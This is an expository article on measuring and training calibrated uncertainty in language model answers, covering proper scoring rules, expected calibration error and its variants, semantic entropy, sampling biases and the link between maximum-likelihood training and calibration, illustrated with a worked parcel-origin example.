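# Calibrated uncertainty over alternative outputs in language models, and what proper scoring rules contribute

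## What is a language model's uncertainty, and what does a proper scoring rule reward?

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The user reads one reply, but the model also gives some probability to an enormous number of others, many of which contain a different answer.

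Whether these probabilities are trustworthy is a separate question from whether the reply is right. Suppose a firm ships 60% of its parcels from Leeds, 30% from York and 10% from Hull, and a user tells a model this and asks where a particular parcel came from. With no other information, the best probabilities are 0.6 for Leeds, 0.3 for York and 0.1 for Hull. One model might give those probabilities, while another might give 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Both models rank Leeds first, so a user who sees only the top answer cannot tell them apart.

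The difference matters when someone has to act on the answer. Suppose a van sent to the wrong warehouse costs £50 and a phone call to check costs £10. If the model gives Leeds a probability of 0.6, sending the van unchecked has an expected cost of £20, so the call is worth making. If the model gives 0.90 instead, the expected cost looks like £5 and the user skips the call, but the van still goes to the wrong place four times in ten. The less likely answers are also useful, since the user can ring York next if Leeds has no record of the parcel. In a medical version of the question, a 10% chance of the third diagnosis could be reason enough for a test. Anyone who oversees a model at work needs the same probabilities to decide which answers to check and when the model should abstain or look for more evidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) names healthcare and law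 as fields where a model has to communicate its uncertainty as well as be accurate.

### From next tokens to answers

Call one complete string of tokens an output. A model gets the probability of an output by multiplication:

p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂),

and so on for longer strings, where the bar reads "given". If every factor matches the true frequency with which that token follows that text, then the product matches the true frequency of the whole string, as Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

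For the parcel, suppose that the model gives the first token "York" a probability of 0.26, "Leeds" 0.24, "Hull" 0.10 and "From" 0.40. After "From" it gives "Leeds" 0.50, "the" 0.40 and "York" 0.10, and everything after that is certain. (Real vocabularies are far larger, and no real model is this tidy.) Six outputs are then possible:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| York | 0.26 |
| Leeds | 0.24 |
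| From Leeds | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 |
| From the Leeds warehouse | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 |
| Hull | 0.10 |
| From York | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

Three of these outputs give the same answer in different words. All outputs that give the same answer form an answer class, and the probability of the class is the sum of its members' probabilities: 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.60 for Leeds, 0.26 + 0.04 = 0.30 for York, and 0.10 for Hull. These sums make up the answer distribution. The most probable answer can differ from the answer given by the most probable single output. In the table, Leeds is the most probable answer, but "York" is the most probable output because the probability of Leeds is divided among three wordings.

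Nobody can compute this sum in full for a real model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of twenty tokens. Researchers instead sample outputs at random and group them by meaning, which has its own difficulties.

### Why the probability spreads out

The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can mean different things. A model that has learned from human writing might well give them to Leeds, York and Hull when asked to "Name a city in Yorkshire", and all three answers are correct. The 0.3 on York is an estimate of how often people give that answer, not a sign of doubt about whether York is correct, and it can be checked only against how often people actually write it. More knowledge would not and should not remove this spread.

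The parcel question has exactly one right answer, but the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine it. Damani and colleagues tested this condition with a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions can be answered only by combining two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, one in another third, and neither in the rest. A model that handles its uncertainty well should spread its probability more widely across answers as more of the evidence is removed. Supplying the missing evidence would resolve this kind of uncertainty.

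A model can also be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, as when it is asked in which of the three cities some minor Victorian architect was born. The question is complete and the answer is on record, but it hardly ever came up in the model's training text. A search engine or a better model would help. Damani and colleagues probe this kind of uncertainty with TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two collections of trivia and obscure facts. Hard mathematics is a similar case. The answer follows from the prompt, but each step of the working may go wrong, and the uncertainty accumulates.

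Statisticians often sort such cases into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. This division is awkward for question answering. The parcel did leave from one warehouse, so in one sense the probability of Leeds is already 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but reply that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. A "true probability" is then a frequency among cases that look alike given the information the model has. Here, it means that 60% of the parcels about which nothing more is known came from Leeds. Users can't tell from an answer distribution alone which source of spread produced it, and those who want to act on it usually have to work that out from the question.

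### Calibration and sharpness

Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the claims a forecaster holds at 70% turn out true. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so forecasters can make their forecasts as sharp as they like by moving probability onto the outcome they consider most likely.

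A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one question from another. If 300 of a thousand yes/no questions have the answer yes, a forecaster who knows only this total can say "30%" every time and be perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster says "90%" for 250 of the questions, of which 225 turn out yes, and "10%" for the other 750, of which 75 turn out yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts separate the questions likely to be yes from those likely to be no. Weather forecasters call the constant forecast climatological, since it amounts to quoting the historical record for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness.

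A calibration test can easily miss the difference. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds, each time drawing a mean at random and then an outcome around that mean. An ideal forecaster knows the mean in each round, while the climatological forecaster does not and always issues the same wide bell curve. A standard test for forecasts of continuous quantities checks whether the outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Both forecasters passed it, as did two others with deliberate errors, although the climatological forecaster fails one of the three stricter notions of calibration that the paper defines. Gneiting and colleagues advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The model that puts 0.90 on Leeds fails that standard because it gave up calibration to become sharper.

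### Scoring rules

A scoring rule puts a number on a forecast once the outcome is known. Write p for the reported probabilities, pᵢ for the probability reported for answer i, and S(p, i) for the score when i turns out to be right. If the true probabilities are q, the expected score of reporting p is

S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i).

A scoring rule is proper if no report p has a better expected score than the true distribution q, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. These inequalities treat the score as a reward, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the literature also treats it as a loss, as most recent work does. They trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. John McCarthy gave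 the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

Three strictly proper rules will be needed, all written as rewards:

- the log score, log pᵢ (natural logarithms in what follows);
- the Brier score, 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²;
- the spherical score, pᵢ / √(Σⱼ pⱼ²).

Training a model to maximise its average log score on the training data is maximum-likelihood estimation. The Brier score is more often written as a loss, the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s. This loss equals 1 minus the reward above, so the two forms rank forecasts identically.

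Two other scoring rules are useful for comparison because neither is strictly proper. The linear score is pᵢ. The zero-one score is 1 if the answer with the highest reported probability is right and 0 if it is wrong. If several answers tie for the highest probability, the point is divided among them. The expected scores below are for four reports about the parcel when the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

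| Report (Leeds, York, Hull) | Log | Brier (reward) | Spherical | Linear | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Sharpened: 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | −1.21 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| All on Leeds: 1, 0, 0 | −∞ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Even: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The log column shows why the honest report has the better expected score. If the parcel came from Leeds, the sharpened report scores better, −0.11 against −0.51. But it scores worse if the parcel came from York (−2.53 against −1.20) or Hull (−3.91 against −2.30), and when the outcomes are weighted by their probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these losses outweigh the gain. A false report lowers the expected Brier score by the squared distance between the reported and true probabilities, here 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.08² ≈ 0.145, which is the gap between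 0.46 and 0.32 before rounding. It lowers the expected log score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), here about 0.31.

Under the linear score, the sharpened report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and putting all the probability on Leeds scores higher still. The rule is therefore improper, even though it gives more credit for more probability on the right answer. Gneiting and Raftery observe that it encourages a forecaster to overstate the probability of whatever seems most likely. The zero-one score is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because every report that ranks Leeds first ties with it. Averaged over many questions, the zero-one score is accuracy, so a calibrated model and an overconfident one with the same top answers have the same accuracy.

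Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it does not determine how the other reports rank. The log and Brier scores both rank the even report, which contains no information, slightly above the sharpened one, while the spherical score ranks it below. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, more generally, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Every real model is imperfect, so the choice of rule can affect which model ranks higher.

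A proper score also measures more than calibration. Waghmare and Ziegel give the standard decomposition of expected loss as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts distinguish between cases), plus the uncertainty inherent in the problem. For the thousand yes/no questions, take the loss to be the Brier score, (p − y)², with y equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster who always says 30% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so the expected loss is the inherent uncertainty, 0.21. The informed forecaster's discrimination reduces this by 0.12, to 0.09. A third forecaster has the same information but says "100%" and "0%" in place of "90%" and "10%", which adds 0.01 of miscalibration and brings the loss to 0.10. This overconfident forecaster still has about half the loss of the perfectly calibrated one who always says 30%. A model can therefore have a better Brier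 score without being better calibrated, so calibration has to be measured separately.

### Why the log score is the only local one

A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on the probability given to the answer that turned out right. The log score is local, but the Brier and spherical scores are not, because both contain the sum of squared probabilities over all the answers. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) is the usual citation for the theorem that the log score is essentially the only proper local rule. As Gneiting and Raftery state it, every proper local rule is a multiple of the logarithm plus a term that depends only on the outcome. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) adds the condition that there must be more than two possible outcomes.

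McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a short proof, applied here to the parcel. Suppose the reward is a smooth function f of the probability given to the right answer, with slope f′. Moving a little probability from Leeds to York, starting from the honest report, lowers the expected score by 0.6 × f′(0.6) and raises it by 0.3 × f′(0.3) per unit moved. These amounts must be equal, because otherwise a small shift one way or the other would give a higher expected score than the honest report. The same must hold whatever the true probabilities are, so x × f′(x) must be the same for every x between 0 and 1. Therefore f′(x) is a constant divided by x, and f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

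The argument fails when there are only two answers. Probability taken from one answer can only go to the other, so the condition relates x only to 1 − x, and many functions satisfy it, including the Brier score. With two answers, the Brier score depends on a single number, because the probability of one answer fixes that of the other.

McCutcheon argues that locality is a virtue, using an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters both give heads a probability of 0.7 but disagree about the die. The first gives 0.1 to tails with a six and 0.2 to tails without, while the second gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads, so the die isn't rolled. The log score treats the two forecasters alike, but the Brier score gives the first 0.860 and the second 0.865. It is a good example, and it is hard to say why the first forecaster should score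 lower.

The case against the log score concerns small probabilities. The score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom McCutcheon quotes, objected that there is usually no good reason to call an event's probability 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the log score can make a comparison of two theories depend on that choice. McCutcheon replies that even a one-in-a-trillion surprise lowers the score by only about 40 bits, and that a forecaster who declares a real possibility impossible deserves the penalty. This reply is fair for a coin toss but less reassuring for a language model, which has to assign tiny probabilities to most of its vocabulary at every step.

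For language models, however, computation has mattered more than this dispute. Shao and colleagues attribute the dominance of the log score to the size of the outcome space. The log score needs only the probability of the training text, which the model can compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The Brier and spherical scores also need a sum of squared probabilities over every string the model could have produced. Scoring one token at a time reduces this to a sum over the vocabulary. The full sum can also be estimated from samples, because it equals the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluation metric that is based on the Brier score and needs only samples. Two long samples are almost never identical, so the direct estimate is very noisy for whole texts. Scoring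 answers instead of outputs avoids the large sum. Once someone has sorted the outputs about the parcel into Leeds, York and Hull, the sum of squares has three terms, and any of the three rules can be used.

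## How is calibration measured when many wordings give the same answer?

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because one token gives the whole answer. If a prompt lists Leeds as A, York as B and Hull as C, the model's probabilities for A, B and C are its answer distribution. Even here, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that researchers have to decide which tokens represent the answer. A vocabulary usually contains one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and some probability may go to tokens that aren't answers. The list also helps the model, which can give Hull a probability even if it would never have produced Hull without the list.

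Most questions come without options, so researchers have to estimate the answer distribution from samples.

### Grouping outputs into answer classes

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call the rule that assigns each output to a class a "collapsing function", written B. They sampled 50 outputs per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. For short or worked answers to mathematics problems, a simple program extracted the final answer and tidied its notation. For trivia answered in full sentences, a second language model reduced each output to a short answer and then judged which short answers meant the same, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" fell into one class. The share of samples in a class estimates that class's probability, so if 30 of 50 outputs about the parcel mean Leeds, the estimate for Leeds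 is 0.6. A dataset of 10,000 questions therefore requires half a million outputs per model.

Their definition of calibration applies to the grouped answers. Write p(z | x) for the probability of output z given prompt x, and B(x, z) for the class of that output. The probability of class k is then

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all outputs z with B(x, z) = k.

Let t be the class with the highest probability, and let y be the reference answer, which goes through B as well. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level c,

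Pr( B(x, y) = t | π(t) = c ) = c.

If a model is calibrated, then among the questions where its top class has a probability of 0.7, that class is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models asked for an immediate answer mostly come close to this, while many post-trained models do not.

The definition applies only to the top class. A model that gave Leeds 0.6, York 0.1 and Hull 0.3 would pass as easily as one that correctly gave York 0.3 and Hull 0.1, although a user who rings Hull second will waste more calls. Full calibration would require every probability in the distribution to be right, but Nakkiran and colleagues point out that estimating how far a model falls short of this is infeasible when there are many classes. B can also group outputs by something other than meaning, such as length or language, and a model may be calibrated under one such rule but not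 another.

### Expected calibration error

Each of these measures needs a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is right for every question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most current benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Llama 3, but say they may have missed isolated cases.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

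ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of questions in bin m and N is the total. Here is a made-up model with a hundred questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.05. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and points below its diagonal indicate overconfidence.

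When confidences lie near a bin edge, a small shift in them can change the ECE sharply. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.699 and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.701 and gets 80% right. A bin edge at 0.7 separates the two groups. Each has a gap of 0.099 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.099. Raising every confidence by 0.002 puts both groups in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.702 and the accuracy is 0.70, and the ECE drops to 0.002. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that the common binned estimates are also not consistent, meaning that they need not approach the true value as the number of questions grows.

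*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) removes the jumps by smoothing. Each question has a residual, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. The method spreads each residual over nearby confidence levels with a bell curve, so that positive and negative residuals at similar confidences cancel. SmoothECE adds up the absolute value of what is left. With a bell curve of width 0.05, the model in the previous paragraph has a SmoothECE of about 0.002 before and after the shift. Such a low value is reasonable because setting every confidence to 0.70 would make the model perfectly calibrated and would change no confidence by more than 0.003.

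The width affects the score, as the number of bins did. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the method's automatic choice of width as one of its merits. Nakkiran and colleagues instead fixed the width at 0.05 to keep their figures comparable with binned ones, and accepted a slightly weaker guarantee. At that width, a SmoothECE of 0.02 guarantees only that the confidences are within 0.07, on average, of perfectly calibrated ones.

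### Why a calibration error needs a proper score beside it

If the model in the table gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 0, but it would be as uninformative as the forecaster who always says 30%. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that SmoothECE, a smoothed version of ECE, also indicates good calibration for such a constant prediction.

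The Brier score does distinguish the two models, and a short derivation shows why. Take all the questions with the same confidence pₖ and let oₖ be the fraction of them answered correctly. Their average squared error is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), where the first part comes from stating the wrong frequency and the second from the variation in outcomes within the group. Let wₖ be the group's share of all questions and o the overall accuracy. The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) over the groups equals o(1 − o) minus the spread of the group accuracies around o, so

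Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

Waghmare and Ziegel give a decomposition that, for the Brier score, is miscalibration minus discrimination (also called resolution) plus irreducible uncertainty. The miscalibration term uses squared gaps where ECE uses absolute ones. The informative model in the table has a Brier score of 0.005 − 0.030 + 0.240 = 0.215, while a constant prediction of 0.6 scores 0 − 0 + 0.240 = 0.240. The constant prediction therefore has a better ECE than the informative model but a higher (worse) Brier score.

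When the outcome is whether a model's own answer is right, the "irreducible" third term depends on the model's accuracy. It is 0.24 at an accuracy of 60% but 0.09 at either 90% or 10%, so a model that gets nearly everything wrong and always gives a low confidence can have an excellent Brier score. It is therefore hard to tell from two models' Brier scores which has the better confidences without also knowing their accuracies. It helps to report the terms separately or plot them. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for diagrams that show sharpness alongside calibration, after finding two recalibration methods hard to compare on SmoothECE plots alone.

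### Measures of ranking

Deciding which answers to check first requires only the order of the confidences. The standard measure of how well that order separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the constant. Halving every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.69 but raises the ECE from 0.05 to 0.275.

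ECE can also improve while AUROC gets worse in real experiments. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Damani and colleagues' method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state its confidence. Averaged over four question sets, ECE improved from 0.173 to 0.163, but AUROC worsened from 0.747 to 0.702. The comparison is rough because the original model's confidence was measured by repeated sampling, while the trained model stated its own. Still, Yu and colleagues describe the trained model as drifting toward a near-constant confidence.

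AUROC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, but many evaluations produce a graded score instead, such as the word overlap between an answer and a reference. Using AUROC then requires a cut-off above which an answer counts as right, and there is no principled way to choose one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied this cut-off for GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions. Using an output's low probability as a sign of uncertainty looked worse than the rival methods when the cut-off was below 0.2 and better than all of them when it was above 0.8.

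Their alternative is rank-calibration, which requires average correctness to fall as uncertainty rises. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between a question's rank in uncertainty and its rank in expected correctness. It needs no cut-off and works for uncertainty measures on any scale. In the table, accuracy rises with confidence, so the RCE is 0 although the ECE is 0.05. Huang and colleagues prove that a confidence measure's RCE and ECE can take any pair of values above 0 and up to ½, so neither can be inferred from the other in that range. A confidence that varies continuously but carries no information has an RCE of ½, but a constant one has an RCE of 0 under their formula because all questions tie in both rankings.

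The choice of correctness score still affects measured calibration without a cut-off. For Llama-2-7b-chat on reading-comprehension questions, one uncertainty measure had an RCE of 0.098 when the score compared numerical representations of the texts and 0.274 when it compared their words.

### One distribution, several confidences

That uncertainty measure was semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. For probabilities pᵢ it is −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. Semantic entropy applies this formula to answer classes instead of individual outputs. In the parcel example, the six outputs have an entropy of 1.67 and the three classes have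 an entropy of 0.90. The remaining 0.77 is uncertainty about wording.

Low semantic entropy shows that a model's samples agree in meaning, but they may agree on a wrong answer. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sampled Claude Opus 4.6 fifty times on each of about 4,300 SimpleQA questions. On average, 84% of the samples fell into the largest class of equivalent answers, but the model's accuracy was 48%.

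Entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted before it can be used in an ECE. Yu and colleagues take the exponential of minus the entropy, which is 1 when all samples agree and falls toward 0 as they spread out. The methods in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) include an entropy-based confidence, the share of samples that agree with the chosen answer, and a version of that share that gives more weight to samples with higher stated confidence. One could also use the chance that two samples agree, which is the sum of the squared class probabilities.

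These numbers are far apart for a single distribution. If a model gives the true probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, on each of a thousand questions like the parcel one, its top answer is right 60% of the time.

| Definition of confidence | Value | Gap from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top class | 0.60 | 0 |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Exponential of minus the entropy | 0.41 | 0.19 |

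The same model is perfectly calibrated by the first definition and badly underconfident by the third. The three values always fall in the same order, and they are equal only when the model divides its probability evenly among the answers it gives or puts all of it on one answer.

Accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. If the user sees one randomly sampled answer instead of the top one, that answer is right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This is also the chance that two samples agree, so that chance is the calibrated confidence, and the probability of the top class is 0.14 too high. Yu and colleagues average accuracy over all sampled answers but derive confidence from entropy, so their method would make the model in this example look underconfident by 0.05.

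In their own data, ECE varied widely with the definition of confidence. They applied five definitions to the same sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any further training. The average ECE was 0.173 with semantic entropy, between 0.11 and 0.20 with three others, and 0.029 with a classifier fitted to predict correctness. The AUROC stayed between 0.717 and 0.750, so all five separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well. Much of what ECE measured here was therefore the scale on which each method expresses agreement, which a fitted correction can repair. An ECE figure means little unless it is reported with the definitions of confidence and accuracy used.

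### Errors from samples, judges and classes

Small samples make a model look too confident. If someone samples the honest parcel model three times and reports the share of the most frequent answer, the result averages 0.71 instead of 0.60. A model that gave all three cities equal probability would average 0.63 instead of 0.33. This happens because the most frequent answer in a small sample has usually come up more often than its probability would predict, an effect auction theorists call the winner's curse. With ties broken at random, the selected answer is York or Hull instead of Leeds in nearly a third of cases, so it is right only 49% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model therefore appears overconfident by about 0.22, the gap between 0.71 and 0.49.

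Wang and colleagues propose using one batch of samples to select the answer and another to measure its frequency. In the parcel example this gives 0.49 on average, which is below the probability of Leeds but matches the accuracy of the selected answer. The bias of either method shrinks exponentially with the number of samples when one answer is well ahead, but only in proportion to the inverse square root of that number when two answers are close.

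They tested both methods on five commercial models and three sets of hard questions. As they increased the number of samples per question from 10 to 50, the ordinary estimate of ECE fell and the held-out estimate rose toward a common value. At 50 samples the two differed by at most 0.02, while the ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, so sampling error could not have produced the overconfidence they found. The held-out estimate was lower for all 15 combinations of model and question set, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Wang and colleagues show that when the top two answers are moderately close, the held-out estimate can fall below the true ECE and be further from it than the ordinary estimate.

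The judge that groups the answers also introduces errors. If it fails to merge "From the Leeds warehouse" with the other wordings of Leeds, the top class's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.44, and a calibrated model looks underconfident. A rule that merges only identical strings makes "York" the top class, at 0.26. A lenient judge that merges York with Leeds gives the combined class a probability of 0.90.

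Judgments of sameness may also be inconsistent. Answer A may match B, and B may match C, even though A does not match C. Yu and colleagues follow Farquhar and colleagues in putting each output into the first class whose first member it matches, so the order of the samples can affect the classes. Comparing every pair among 16 samples takes 120 judgments, so they also tried a method that needs less computation and treats two answers as the same if they share enough words. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training, the switch raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.077 to 0.121 and lowered it on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, from 0.200 to 0.161. The average ECE over four question sets barely changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden both differences.

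Some decisions about how to group outputs into classes are judgment calls rather than errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs its judge to put "I'm pretty sure it's X" in the same class as "X". This is reasonable for finding out which answer the model gives, but it counts hedged and unhedged outputs equally. If a model answers "1879" in some samples and "March 1879" in others, whether it has given one answer or two depends on whether the month matters to the person asking. Some prompts, such as "Name a city in Yorkshire", have several correct answers. A model could be right every time with a confidence of 0.6, and an ECE computed in the usual way would record a gap of 0.4 although nothing is wrong. A page of text makes many claims at once, so it has no single answer class.

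## Does maximum-likelihood training produce calibrated uncertainty over answers?

One setting of a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, defines a probability for every output the model could produce. The log score is best when all of those probabilities are right. A common complaint about maximum-likelihood training is that it produces a "point estimate", a single best guess with no uncertainty attached. This is true only of the parameters, because training ends with one value for each.

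If 600 of 1,000 similar parcel records in the training text end with "Leeds", 300 with "York" and 100 with "Hull", training favours giving those cities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The same holds for whole texts because, as Shao and colleagues note, the log score gives the same loss whether a text is scored token by token or all at once.

### What one setting of the parameters leaves out

A single setting does omit uncertainty about the model itself. Given only three records, two from Leeds and one from York, maximum likelihood gives the cities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. It would give exactly the same after three thousand records in those proportions, although three records are a poor reason to rule out Hull. A Bayesian would instead keep every possible set of probabilities, weight each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the records, and average the predictions. If all sets were equally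 plausible beforehand, this amounts to adding one imaginary record per city, which gives 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. After three thousand records the two methods agree to within 0.001. (A real language model would not give Hull exactly zero, because it learns from many similar texts at once, but it has the same blind spot about facts it has rarely seen.)

Averaging over models also splits the uncertainty into two parts. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, give the standard formula, in which Y is the answer, x the question and θ the parameters:

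H(Y | x) = H(Y | x, θ) + I(Y, θ | x).

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The right side is the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for how much they disagree. Suppose two equally plausible models assign Leeds, York and Hull probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.90. The models' own entropies average 0.68, so the remaining 0.22 comes from disagreement. Someone who has trained only the first model sees 0.9 on Leeds and can't calculate the disagreement term.

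Training several large models is expensive, so Cox and colleagues vary the wording of the question instead and let θ stand for the paraphrase. They chose this approach because of evidence that models can give quite different answer distributions to questions with the same meaning. Pooling answers across paraphrases gave better uncertainty estimates than drawing all answers from one wording. But they measured this with AUROC, so the improvement is in ranking and not necessarily in calibration.

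Averaging several models' predictions doesn't always improve calibration. The highest probability in the average can't exceed the average of the models' highest probabilities, so averaging tends to lower confidence. This helps when the models are overconfident, but can make the average underconfident when they are already well calibrated.

### Why training should remove miscalibration

Strict propriety identifies the best possible model, but no real model is that good. Nakkiran and colleagues make an argument that rests on a much weaker assumption, that a trained model has no easy improvements left.

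If a model's top answer class is right on only 60% of the questions where it has a probability of 0.7, lowering that probability to 0.6 on all of them reduces the average loss (the negative log score). This doesn't require knowing which questions the model gets wrong. The adjustment scales down the probabilities of all outputs in the class by one factor and scales up those of all other outputs by another. When the top answer is right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.288, whatever the right answer was, because all the other outputs gained in proportion. The average loss therefore falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 ≈ 0.023 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per question.

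The same calculation works for any confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the probability of every output in the top class by e^τ and rescale so that the total is 1. The average loss changes by

log(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ.

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a, the gap between confidence and accuracy. The curve is convex, so if the slope there is zero, no other value of τ gives a lower loss. An adjustment of this kind can therefore reduce the loss exactly when the model is miscalibrated at that confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answer class if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss, even when τ can differ between confidence levels. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose loss these adjustments can lower only slightly, and extend it to other proper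 losses by changing the adjustment to suit the loss.

This theorem doesn't establish that real models are calibrated, because training also has to find the adjustments, and a gain of 0.023 nats is small when an answer may run to twenty tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that, after training, no adjustment a base model could easily learn would lower its loss further. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues supports a related claim about what larger and smaller networks can represent, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models. It is consistent with how developers train them. They watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas people who train image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving. Nakkiran and colleagues think this continued training is why some image classifiers are badly overconfident.

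Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. In the parcel example, the model starts its reply with "York" (0.26), "Leeds" (0.24), "Hull" (0.10) or "From" (0.40), and the Leeds outputs total 0.60. To bring Leeds down to 0.50, the model has to lower the first token "Leeds" to 0.20 and raise "York" to 0.325 and "Hull" to 0.125. It must also lower "From" to 0.35, because nine-tenths of the replies that start with "From" go on to name Leeds and the rest name York. The model can make this last change correctly only if it can predict which answer will follow "From".

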